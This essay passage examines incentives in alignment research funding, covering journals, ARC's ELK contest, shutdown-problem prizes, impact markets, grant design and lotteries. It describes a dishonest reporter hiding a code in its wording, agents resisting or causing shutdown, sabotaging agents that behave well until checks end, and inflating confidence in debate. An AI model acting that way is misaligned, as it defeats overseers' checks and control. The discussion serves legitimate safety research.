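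The organisers are also building a tool to find mistakes that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. If the tool proves accurate, the journal might automatically return flagged papers to their authors. The organisers recognised that this would shift work onto authors and would be fair only if the flagged problems were consistently real.

AI review tools are better at checking correctness than relevance. The post describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, which gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review for less than $1 a paper. Authors and conference reviewers who answered a survey rated these reviews above human ones for finding technical errors. Their most common complaint was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. If software can catch most errors for a few dollars, the journal could spend more of its $3,000 on asking people what a theorem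 is good for. But some respondents feared that authors would start tailoring their papers to the AI reviewers.

### A new badge to write for

One of the journal's stated aims is to make the best alignment research legible to outsiders, including funders. It also needs prestige to attract that research, and MacKinlay and colleagues drew partly on the economics of prestige to argue how the journal could help the field. Journals often seek prestige by rejecting most submissions. The philosophers Handfield and Zollman warn in *Rejection Rates Should Not Be a Measure of Journal Quality* that using rejection rates to measure quality could further degrade peer review. The Alignment Journal is considering a modest standard for acceptance, with awards for outstanding papers. Its organisers acknowledge that most of the prestige would then depend on editors' choices, which are less transparent than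 reviewers' decisions and harder to appeal.

A funder who reads the Alignment Journal's summaries could learn much more about an applicant's work than from a list of publications. Someone deciding on dozens of small grants in a few days may look only for the journal's name or an award. In that case, authors would have a new credential to write for, and they would soon learn what the journal's reviewers like. An irrelevant theorem would still be less likely to earn that credential than to earn karma, because the journal pays people to read closely. The summaries also can't help a newcomer who has a promising proposal but no finished paper.

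The journal's rules should make some of these effects observable. Every submission must be public as a preprint, so anyone can compare the version first posted with the one the journal published. If authors often add theorems between the two, readers should be able to tell from the summaries whether the theorems support the main claims. It will be harder to find out who wanted the theorems, because the review discussion is private. The April plans would, however, let reviewers publish their own comments.

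## Prizes and payment after the work is done

A prize can reward an idea only a few pages long, while the Alignment Journal can only help someone who has finished a paper. Entrants also don't have to convince a funder before they start. Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, ran a contest in which a proposal won if the judges couldn't break it with the objections they had already published.

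### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how people could get an AI model to report information it has when they cannot check its answers. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a model called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. To forecast that footage, the predictor probably has to represent the theft in its internal state. Developers could train a second model, the reporter, to read this state and answer questions about the diamond, but only on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer. In those cases, a reporter that honestly translates the predictor's state gives the same answers as one that works out what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers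 differ only when the camera misleads people, and then nobody can tell which kind of reporter they have. ARC wanted a training method that would produce the honest one.

### A game of proposals and counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of the situations that had defeated earlier ideas. For example, honest translation might take far more computation than imitating a person, and a thief might tamper so well that no later check would reveal it. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if it handled everything on the list, so that the breaker needed a new objection, even if that objection then defeated it. ARC offered up to $50,000 for an idea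 it had not considered if the idea seemed promising enough or took a new insight to break.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Nobody won the maximum prize of $50,000, and ARC described a counterexample to every family of winning proposals.

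The largest group of winners suggested rewarding a reporter if its answers helped another AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words. ARC thought such codes would essentially always be available, so proposals that the codes could defeat earned only an honourable mention. Other entrants restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with one another. To break these proposals, ARC had to assume that a reporter could hide its code in a consistent but false story about things people can't observe. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded these proposals prizes.

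### The thief and the screen

The Alignment Research Center gave eight people a total of $70,000 in the first round of its ELK contest (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). Sam Marks, who won $20,000, proposed that developers require the reporter to be continuous, meaning that its answers should not jump when the world has hardly changed.

Suppose a thief tries to hide a robbery by raising a screen in front of the camera, with a film of the undisturbed room playing on it. Raising the screen takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. On the tenth, it goes up between two camera frames, so a viewer notices nothing. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, and an honest reporter would describe them almost identically. A reporter that imitates a viewer would report the diamond gone in the first nine robberies but safe in the tenth. Developers could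 therefore penalise a reporter for giving very different answers when the predictor's internal state is nearly the same.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting "not" into "the diamond is on the pedestal" changes the predictor's internal state by one word but reverses the honest answer, so the honest reporter incurs the penalty. If the camera shows the diamond in both cases, the imitator answers "yes" both times and avoids the penalty, which therefore favours the wrong reporter.

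Developers might try to make the predictor use a smoother description, for example one that changes gradually over time. ARC replied that the world can change abruptly, and that a slightly different push can leave a ball in a very different place a few seconds later. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

### Why a theorem would not have helped

Marks's idea could easily have been presented as a theorem. As an invented version, suppose that training selects the reporter with the lowest value of

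C + λJ

where C measures how complex the reporter is, J measures how much its answers jump, and λ is the weight developers give to jumps. If the honest reporter is more complex than the imitator by an amount c, but less jumpy by an amount j, training selects it whenever λ is greater than c/j. The proof takes one line, though an author could spend several pages defining distances between internal states.

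None of this would have made the proposal harder to break. When the predictor represents the world in sentences, the honest reporter is the jumpier one, so a larger λ makes the problem worse. The theorem is correct, but its assumption is false in the case that matters. Because the judges were looking for such cases, an entrant had little to gain from a more impressive proof.

Vague proposals did not earn prizes either. ARC wanted to understand how to implement each proposal without guessing what the entrant meant. It also advised anyone proposing a penalty to find at least one concrete case, with all nine listed features, where the penalty favoured the honest reporter. Formalism would have been useful if it made a proposal clearer to implement or helped find such a case.

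This argument rests on the contest's rules. ARC didn't publish all the entries or compare formal ones with informal ones. Some direct testimony comes from an earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize. Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* reported its results after the fourth round in 2018. In the discussion, one researcher admitted to being reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, partly for subjective reasons. An essay without them had seemed suitable for the prize, and without the prize the researcher would probably have written it much later or not at all.

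### What judging by counterexample requires

ARC's rule worked as well as it did because ARC had already spent months turning a broad worry into a specific problem. It could say what an honest reporter was and list the situations a proposal had to handle. A contest for the best definition of "agent" would have no such list, and entrants could dismiss a counterexample by saying they had meant something else.

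The judges struggled even though the problem was clear. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it did not plan to correct mistakes because it lacked the time. Some entrants proposed limiting how much of the predictor's state a reporter could read. The counterexample to one version had the same structure as a published one but was not technically identical, so the judges were unsure whether it counted as new. They usually didn't have to decide, because most of these proposals had other components that required a more complex counterexample.

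ARC had also decided before anybody entered that a proposal had to handle its worst cases, though it conceded that these might never come up in practice. An entrant could not win by arguing that the worst cases were too unlikely to matter, however good the argument.

Finding enough expert time would be harder today, because an entrant can ask a language model for dozens of plausible proposals. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 contest, about estimating what random neural networks do by analysing their internal workings, uses automatic scores to narrow the field. Besides prizes for the best scores, it offers $10,000 in one phase and $20,000 in the next for the method that most improves understanding. Judges will probably start with the written explanations of the highest-scoring methods, according to the contest's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. Entrants may use language models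 freely, but should label as guesswork any explanation they haven't checked. Judges may skip an entry if they notice dubious claims stated without caveats, which makes mathiness risky for the entrant. However, a contest can only use automatic scores to narrow the field if its entries can be scored by a computer.

### Theorems in the shutdown contest

The AI Alignment Awards, which named their winners in 2023, relied on the judges' overall opinion instead of a list of counterexamples. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The other was the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful agent that neither prevents its off switch from being pressed nor causes it to be pressed.

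The contests drew 118 entries and awarded seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 (*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*). In the shutdown contest, the two largest prizes, worth $27,000 of the $39,000 in main prizes, went to entries built around theorems.

The smaller of these prizes, $11,000, went to Maximilian Snyder for proving that two attractive conditions conflict. Under the first, an agent choosing between two actions with the same chance of shutdown should prefer the one with higher expected utility. Under the second, it should prefer an action that is better both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, even if the two actions differ in how likely they make shutdown. An agent that violates the second condition might give up some utility just to influence whether people switch it off.

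The following invented numbers show the conflict:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The second condition requires the agent to prefer A to B, since A is better by 1 in either event. B and C have the same chance of shutdown, so the first condition requires it to prefer B to C. By the same reasoning, it must prefer C to D and D to A. These preferences are therefore circular, so no agent with consistent preferences can meet both conditions.

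This result is easy, but it passes the deletion test because the two conditions sound compatible and it shows that they aren't. Nate Soares, who judged it, expected it to be useful for analysing other proposals, since anyone making a proposal must say which condition it gives up. Elliott Thornley won $16,000 for two more general theorems and a proposed solution. Soares praised how Thornley separated the problem into assumptions, but thought the entry should have been "significantly more distilled". He didn't mention the difficulty of the mathematics as a merit in either case.

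The other winners varied. One shutdown prize went to experiments on language models. The $11,000 winner in the goal misgeneralisation contest supplied a mathematical framework. The judge, John Wentworth, praised the entrant's grasp of the problem but did not think the proposal particularly promising. Another entry won $5,000 even though Wentworth found little technical development in it. Nothing in the judges' comments suggests that they mistook formalism for insight, but the comments cover only the winners.

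An entrant could still have tried to guess what the judges liked. Soares was the lead author of the 2015 paper that the shutdown contest was based on, and Thornley presented his theorems as more general versions of the theorems in that paper. When the contest opened, a researcher who had worked on the shutdown problem wondered how entries with less radical ideas would fare. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that only a scientific revolution could solve alignment. ARC's judges had also helped to define the problem they were judging, and they awarded prizes at their discretion. Entrants could at least learn from the published counterexamples what those judges would object to.

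### Who can afford to enter

Interest in the AI Alignment Prize faded within four rounds. The first round attracted over 40 entries and paid six winners a total of $15,000, according to *AI alignment prize winners and next round*. The fourth offered $20,000 in prizes but attracted only ten entries, and the organisers stopped running the prize. One organiser concluded that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000.

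In the discussion that followed, one person looked at the prize's 16 awards and could find no winner with a full-time job outside alignment. Every winner, they said, either worked on alignment full time or had financial support that left them time for it. One winner partly disagreed, having developed an entry as a student in perhaps five to ten spare hours a week. Someone else suspected that newcomers had given up because the winning work looked more polished than anything they could produce.

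ARC's contest took less time to enter. A co-author of its report guessed that, starting from the finished report, she would have needed about 20 hours to produce an entry with an even chance of winning $5,000. That comes to $125 an hour on average, which is good pay for a researcher with a salary or savings. Someone between grants also has to consider the even chance of earning nothing for those 20 hours. Her estimate was probably too optimistic for most people, since ARC gave only 32 main prizes for 197 proposals. Longer projects are riskier still. The $500 bounty on natural latents would have covered only a small part of the month that Lorell spent getting a computer-checked proof.

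Prizes also tend to overlook people who help with somebody else's entry. ARC gave a few small awards for proposals that people had made before the contest. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one recipient estimated that they would have been half as likely to think of the idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. They attributed half the value to the two contributions combined, split that half equally, and suggested giving Viteri 25% of the prize, which ARC apparently did. Few contests have a rule for crediting this kind of help, although a critic who finds the flaw in a theorem may contribute as much as its author.

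### Paying once the value is clearer

A funder can also wait and pay for work that has already proved useful. In 2015, a small experiment called the Impact Purchase offered to buy shares in the good that finished projects had done. Its first round drew eight submissions, from research to party planning, according to *Impact purchase first round results* (2015). The buyers paid $600 for half of the impact of an essay on donation matching and $400 for 3% of the impact of a series of fan parties, and stressed that their evaluations were rough. By the final round they had spent $5,000 of a planned $10,000. They then asked sellers for only a price and a one-sentence description, according to *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015).

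Researchers who are paid only afterwards still need money while they work, so supporters of the idea have proposed "impact markets", in which investors provide money in advance. Suppose an investor gives a researcher $20,000 in return for half of any later payment. If a funder eventually pays $60,000 for the result, each receives $30,000. If the work turns out to be worthless, the researcher keeps the $20,000 and the investor loses it.

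Manifund, the grants platform, began as an attempt at such a market, starting with forecasting projects. In *What happened to impact markets?*, a 2026 retrospective, it reported that its plan to prove the idea through small trials "didn't pan out". Few people had the skill and time to assess projects as investors, and coordinating everyone was too expensive for the sums involved. Manifund moved on to ordinary grants, though it still thinks impact markets could work on a larger scale. A commenter pointed out that the promise of later payment gives researchers little incentive unless they are confident the money will arrive.

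These trials did not test whether paying after the work is done would reduce mathiness in alignment theory. It might if funders waited until a result's relevance was clear, but that can take years. A funder who rewarded the power-seeking theorems when NeurIPS accepted them in 2021 would have paid for a paper that Turner, by 2024, sometimes fantasised about retracting. Adding investors doesn't solve this problem, because an investor choosing between two theorists has to predict which one a later funder will want to pay. If that funder is likely to be impressed by theorems, the investor will prefer the theorist who writes them.

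## Grant practices that ask for less display

Most researchers need money before they could win a prize, so funders have to judge proposals instead of finished work. This gives applicants a reason to make their proposals look rigorous. A funder could weaken that incentive by shortening the application, choosing the problems itself, giving longer grants, or choosing among good proposals by lottery. Alignment funders already use short applications and publish lists of problems, but nobody seems to have compared the results with those of other methods. The evidence on long grants comes from the life sciences, and the evidence on lotteries comes mainly from health research and the humanities.

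### Short first applications

Applicants to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical AI safety research, began with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, typically on grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and expected to answer each applicant within two weeks. It would then ask promising applicants for research plans, a timeline and a budget. For small grants, it thought these and a short video call would probably be enough.

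A 300-word proposal has enough room to state a claim and explain why it matters, but little room for formalism. Researchers can find out whether the funder cares about a question before they spend weeks on theorems about it. Suppose 800 people apply, a full proposal takes 80 hours to write, and a short one takes eight. If everyone writes a full proposal, applicants spend 64,000 hours. If everyone writes a short one and the funder invites 100 people to write full proposals, applicants spend 14,400 hours.

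With a short form, evaluators learn less about the idea and may give more weight to the person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also started its Alignment Project grants with a short form. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave applicants 500 words for the problem, 500 for deliverables and 200 for the budget, and required a link to their career history and a list of the team's five most relevant outputs. A newcomer with no publications has little to list, and the word limits leave little room for the few pages of sound mathematics that might be the best evidence of her ability. On Freelancer.com, employers gave more weight to reputation once written proposals became less informative. A strict word limit could have the same effect.

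Short applications are also easy to write in large numbers. Open Philanthropy let people submit several and encouraged them to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. With a language model, an applicant can now write twenty pitches in an afternoon, and promising a proof takes no extra effort. The evaluator can't check that promise until the second stage.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has kept the format in at least one other field. For its 2026 biosecurity call, it first asked applicants for at most 500 words. More calls in technical safety seem likely because MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes placements with the funder's technical safety team, lists drafting part of a future call as a possible task.

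The 2025 call also offered "planning grants" of three or six months for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI. Recipients could use the time to write about their plans in more depth, discuss them with advisers and look for partners. Like the payment MIRI received for its time in the 2016 review, a planning grant pays researchers for the time they spend explaining an unfamiliar idea. They still have to impress the funder, because they must win the planning grant and then the full one.

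### Problems chosen by the funder

A funder can also say in advance what would make a theorem relevant. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the 21 research areas in its call for proposals, includes theoretical work on what neural networks tend to learn. Applicants in this area had to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic settings and check that real networks don't commonly violate their claims. Turner's first power-seeking paper assumes optimal agents, so it would probably not have met these conditions.

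Open Philanthropy was more wary of research into the nature of agency, which includes much of agent foundations. It set a high bar for such proposals because the topic had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and it admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones. A funder that can't judge a subject is right to be cautious. But a high bar reduces funding for good theory as well as for mathiness, and it gives those who still apply more reason to look exceptional.

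AISI went further and published detailed problems for researchers to solve. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and the total later reached £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. That works out at about £450,000 per project. In February 2026, officials expected a second round that summer (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). AISI has since closed applications and said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants (AISI's *The Alignment Project*).

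The list has several theoretical sections. AISI's *Learning Theory* covers how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations, and *Economic Theory and Game Theory* covers incentives for strategic AI agents. Many of the problems in *Computational Complexity Theory* concern debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check directly.

In one version of debate, an AI system called the prover breaks a difficult claim into simpler ones. Another system, the estimator, judges how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one to break down further, and this repeats until the pieces are simple enough for a person to check. Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, a prover playing this game well will mostly make correct claims.

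One condition is that the answer does not depend on a single uncertain step, for example because several independent pieces of evidence support it. Suppose a claim starts with even odds, and each piece of evidence points to the truth 80% of the time. If three independent pieces support the claim, it is about 98% likely to be true. If all three repeat the same source, it is only 80% likely. An AI system could therefore make people overconfident by presenting one argument in three forms. AISI asks how to tell when evidence is independent in practice, and how to test which subjects meet the condition. Answering these questions would help people decide whether to rely on debate at all.

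Another problem on the list is to remove one factor from a bound on the estimator's complexity, or prove that it can't be removed. A solution could be elegant, and it would matter if that factor made debate impractical. It would matter much less if real debates failed the independence condition. An applicant can therefore take a problem from the list and produce a theorem with little relevance.

Even so, the list has advantages. The people who wrote it had months to think about relevance, whereas someone reading 800 applications has minutes for each. They also explain why each problem matters, which gives critics something specific to dispute, and they are open about weak assumptions. For example, they note that the debate theorems assume everyone knows the fragile steps in an argument, which they call unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

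The main drawback is that the funder's mistakes affect many projects at once. If 20 theoretical projects each have a 30% chance of being relevant, the expected number of relevant projects is six, whether or not those chances are independent. If they are independent, the chance that all 20 are irrelevant is less than 0.1%. If all 20 depend on one assumption, such as that developers will use debate, that chance is 70%.

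AISI acknowledged that much of its list focused on debate and similar methods because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. It told applicants not to read the extra detail as a sign of importance, and welcomed proposals on other problems. But one of AISI's senior researchers had helped prove the debate theorems that many of the problems aim to refine. Someone in that position knows where the proofs are weak, but is also likely to think they are worth improving.

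Applicants can game a list of priority areas by fitting existing work to it. Applicants chose one on the Alignment Project form, so a game theorist with an unrelated theorem could add a paragraph about supervising AI. A requirement to discuss a particular result is just as easy to satisfy. Open Philanthropy wanted some learning theory proposals to engage with the "no free lunch" theorem, but Lipton and Steinhardt had found researchers citing it loosely to justify their methods.

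AISI gave each shortlisted team a researcher to help improve its proposal over three or four weeks, and a separate panel then assessed the proposal. These discussions might expose a superficial connection to alignment, or they might teach the applicant to describe it more convincingly. AISI could find out which happens more often by comparing what grantees publish with their earlier papers. If a grantee has only added a new introduction to an old theorem, AISI has rewarded presentation.

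One of the projects AISI described at least includes a check on relevance. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a way to train AI models whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. They plan to test the method at a meaningful scale and find out whether its predictability gives people practical control over what a model learns, which a correct theorem about the distribution would not be enough to show.

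### Longer grants to people

The terms of a grant can also put pressure on a theorist after it is awarded. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI had no preference between theory and experiments, but it recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, and that projects in the programme generally last six to 24 months. It normally paid monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones. If a team couldn't finish and had no valid reason, the funders might stop paying or ask for part of the money back.

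These rules protect public money, but they suit work with predictable results. A theorist who must promise milestones has reason to choose a theorem she already knows how to prove. Other funders allow somewhat longer. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is for projects lasting one to three years.

The best-known evidence for longer and more forgiving support comes from American biomedical research. In the mid-1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large charity, appointed scientists for five years at a time, tolerated early failures and let them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, mostly supported defined projects, with shorter review cycles and less tolerance for failure at renewal. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists whom HHMI appointed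 between 1993 and 1995 with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes.

The two groups were not identical, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled those of HHMI scientists. They then compared how each group's output changed after appointment. The HHMI scientists published an estimated 39% more papers than they would have otherwise, and 97% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. Azoulay and colleagues also found signs that the HHMI scientists explored newer lines of research.

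However, HHMI did not choose its scientists at random. Its reviewers look for people on the verge of important work, and they may notice promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. Such people might have outperformed their peers with any funder. Weighting can adjust only for differences that the researchers measured.

Azoulay and colleagues replied that the HHMI scientists also had more failures. These scientists published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper, which suggests that they took more risks and were not simply rising stars. But anyone who publishes 39% more papers will probably have more failures too, which weakens this evidence. The increase in highly cited papers is harder to explain by volume. HHMI also provided generous funding and prestige, so the study can't isolate the effect of patience.

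It also measured success by citations, a form of legible output. A theorist with five secure years might write more highly cited papers that are no more relevant to AI safety. Nobody has published a comparable study of alignment researchers, so the case for long grants in this field rests on analogy and on reasoning about incentives. The imagined researcher on six-month grants would have had to explain a collapsed proof in February 2026, but with a three-year grant from April 2025 she would have had a computer-checked theorem long before her renewal.

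Long grants to theorists need not be expensive. The average Alignment Project award would fund one person at £90,000 a year for five years. The greater drawback is that a funder who chooses badly is stuck with the choice and has less money left for newcomers.

Funding people rather than projects also encourages researchers to display rigor earlier. If one decision will settle their next five years, they have a strong reason to build an impressive record beforehand, perhaps with easy theorems. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, has made selection even more personal by requiring nominations. It said in its *Grant Program* that it had limited capacity to evaluate work, so it could consider only researchers nominated by experts with strong track records. This removes much of the incentive to make a proposal look more rigorous than it is, but it gives researchers a reason to seek the experts'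 favor.

### Lotteries above a threshold

A lottery among proposals that meet a basic standard removes the incentive to polish them beyond that standard. Suppose 100 people apply for ten grants and 40 of their proposals meet the standard. If evaluators rank the proposals, the person in 11th place would gain a grant by moving up one place. If the funder draws lots among the 40, each has a 25% chance, regardless of any further improvements.

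An applicant just below the standard can still go from no chance of funding to a 25% chance by adding a theorem that impresses an evaluator. The lottery therefore moves the incentive to impress evaluators to applicants near the threshold. It would reduce mathiness most if the standard covered correctness and relevance but not difficulty.

The argument for lotteries is strongest where evaluators can't reliably rank good proposals. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports that 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications and showed essentially no agreement about which were better. NIH had eventually judged all 25 good enough to fund, so the experiment doesn't suggest that reviewers can't recognise bad proposals.

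New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Of the 126 who replied, 63% supported the lottery for these grants, but only 40% supported it for other kinds. Winners supported it more than losers did. Respondents generally said the lottery hadn't reduced the time they spent on their applications, which would make sense if they still worried about meeting the threshold for entering it.

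In 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began using a lottery to award its small research grants. It later reported that awards had gone to a wider range of institutions and to more people from ethnic minorities than in earlier rounds, though changes in who applied may explain part of this. The results don't show whether researchers wrote plainer proposals or did better work. No alignment funder appears to have tried a lottery.

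Alignment funders would also have particular reasons to hesitate before drawing lots. If one adviser really can pick out the most relevant theory, a lottery ignores that judgement. Funders could limit the loss by combining the two methods, as the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, did when it had a jury choose some projects in one of its programmes and drew lots for others. Funders would also need to allow each person only one entry, because someone with a language model could otherwise write ten proposals that meet the standard and have ten chances of being drawn.

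A lottery also lets a funder compare winners with losers later without the selection problem in the HHMI study, because chance separates the two groups. The funder could draw lots for the length of a grant too, giving some qualified applicants one year and others three.

Alignment grant rounds are small, however. Suppose AISI had funded 30 of its 101 shortlisted proposals outright and drawn 30 more by lot from the remaining 71. Experts could later judge how many of the 30 winners and 41 losers had produced something relevant. If 50% of the losers had, roughly 80% of the winners would need to have done so for the comparison to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Several funders would probably have to pool their results to detect a smaller one.

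### A review form for a theoretical proposal

Each of these practices still leaves somebody to decide whether a theorem is relevant. A short form could help by asking every applicant four questions:

- What do you claim, in plain words?
- Which of your assumptions is most likely to fail in real systems?
- What does the theorem rule out?
- What would make you stop?

Imagine a proposal about a company whose AI agent makes 100,000 changes to its software. The company worries that the agent might sabotage some of them, but has time to check only 1,000. The applicant wants to prove something about how well random checks work. For simplicity, suppose that checking a sabotaged change always reveals the sabotage.

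A decorative version of the proposal claims that random checks can make such agents safe to use. Its theorem is that if 1,000 random checks find no sabotage, the company can be 95% confident that the agent sabotages fewer than 0.3% of its changes. This calculation is standard, but the applicant spends twelve pages of difficult and correct mathematics extending it to infinite sequences of changes.

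A more useful version has a two-line proof. If the company checks one change in every hundred and picks them without any information about their contents, an agent that sabotages one change at random will escape 99% of the time, however the company chooses. The applicant proposes to work out how much information about suspicious changes the company would need to do better.

| Question | Decorative theorem | Useful theorem |
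|---|---|---|
| What do you claim? | If random checks find no sabotage, sabotage is probably rare | Checking 1% of changes blindly catches a single act of sabotage only 1% of the time |
| Which assumption is most likely to fail? | The agent sabotages changes at a steady rate, now and later | The company can't tell which changes look suspicious |
| What does it rule out? | A rate of sabotage above 0.3%, if the assumption holds | Any blind way of choosing 1,000 changes that reliably does better |
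| What would make you stop? | Failing to extend the proof to infinite sequences | Tests in which existing monitors put nearly all sabotaged changes in the most suspicious 1% |

A reader can see the decorative theorem's weakness without reading its proof. The theorem supports a claim about the rate of sabotage, which falls short of the safety promised in the proposal. A rate just below 0.3% would allow almost 300 sabotaged changes, and one might be enough to cause a disaster. The steady-rate assumption also excludes the agent people worry about most, which would behave well until the checks ended. AISI similarly noted in its research agenda that learning theory usually treats a system's rare errors as random, but an advanced AI system might be able to choose when they happen.

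The stopping conditions differ too. The first applicant would stop only for a mathematical reason, so no discovery about AI could end the project. The second applicant names an experiment that could make the theorem unimportant. The second applicant's theorem is also much easier to prove, so an evaluator who rewarded difficulty would fund the wrong proposal.

The form would take applicants an hour or two, but evaluating the answers would take more work because anyone can ask a language model for four plausible ones. A funder could have a referee read the mathematics and answer the same questions without seeing the applicant's answers. If the applicant says that the theorem rules out dangerous agents and the referee says that it rules out only a steady rate of sabotage above 0.3%, the funder can see that the applicant has overstated the result. At the rates the Alignment Journal has proposed,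 an ordinary review of a 20-page proposal would cost $500, which is reasonable for a large grant but a lot for one of $5,000.

No funder has tested this form as a whole, though some have used similar questions. Open Philanthropy asked advisers about safety when it reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, and its 2025 conditions for theory address much the same issues as the form's question about assumptions. ARC's contest rules made entrants think about what would break their proposals.

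The form could also be unfair to early theoretical work. In 2016, Garrabrant could have explained logical induction in plain words and described the exploitable beliefs it rules out, but he might have struggled to name a result that would make him stop. Wentworth often didn't know which setting was right until he had tried several. For a first small grant, a funder could accept "I don't know yet" as an answer and ask the applicant to spend part of the money finding out.

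Applicants for larger grants could still name a stopping condition that will almost certainly never occur, so the funder can ask the referee how likely it is. If the referee says 1%, the applicant has promised very little. If the referee says 30%, the funder should be willing to renew the grant of someone who stops for that reason and proposes a better question, because otherwise few grantees will report that the condition has been met.
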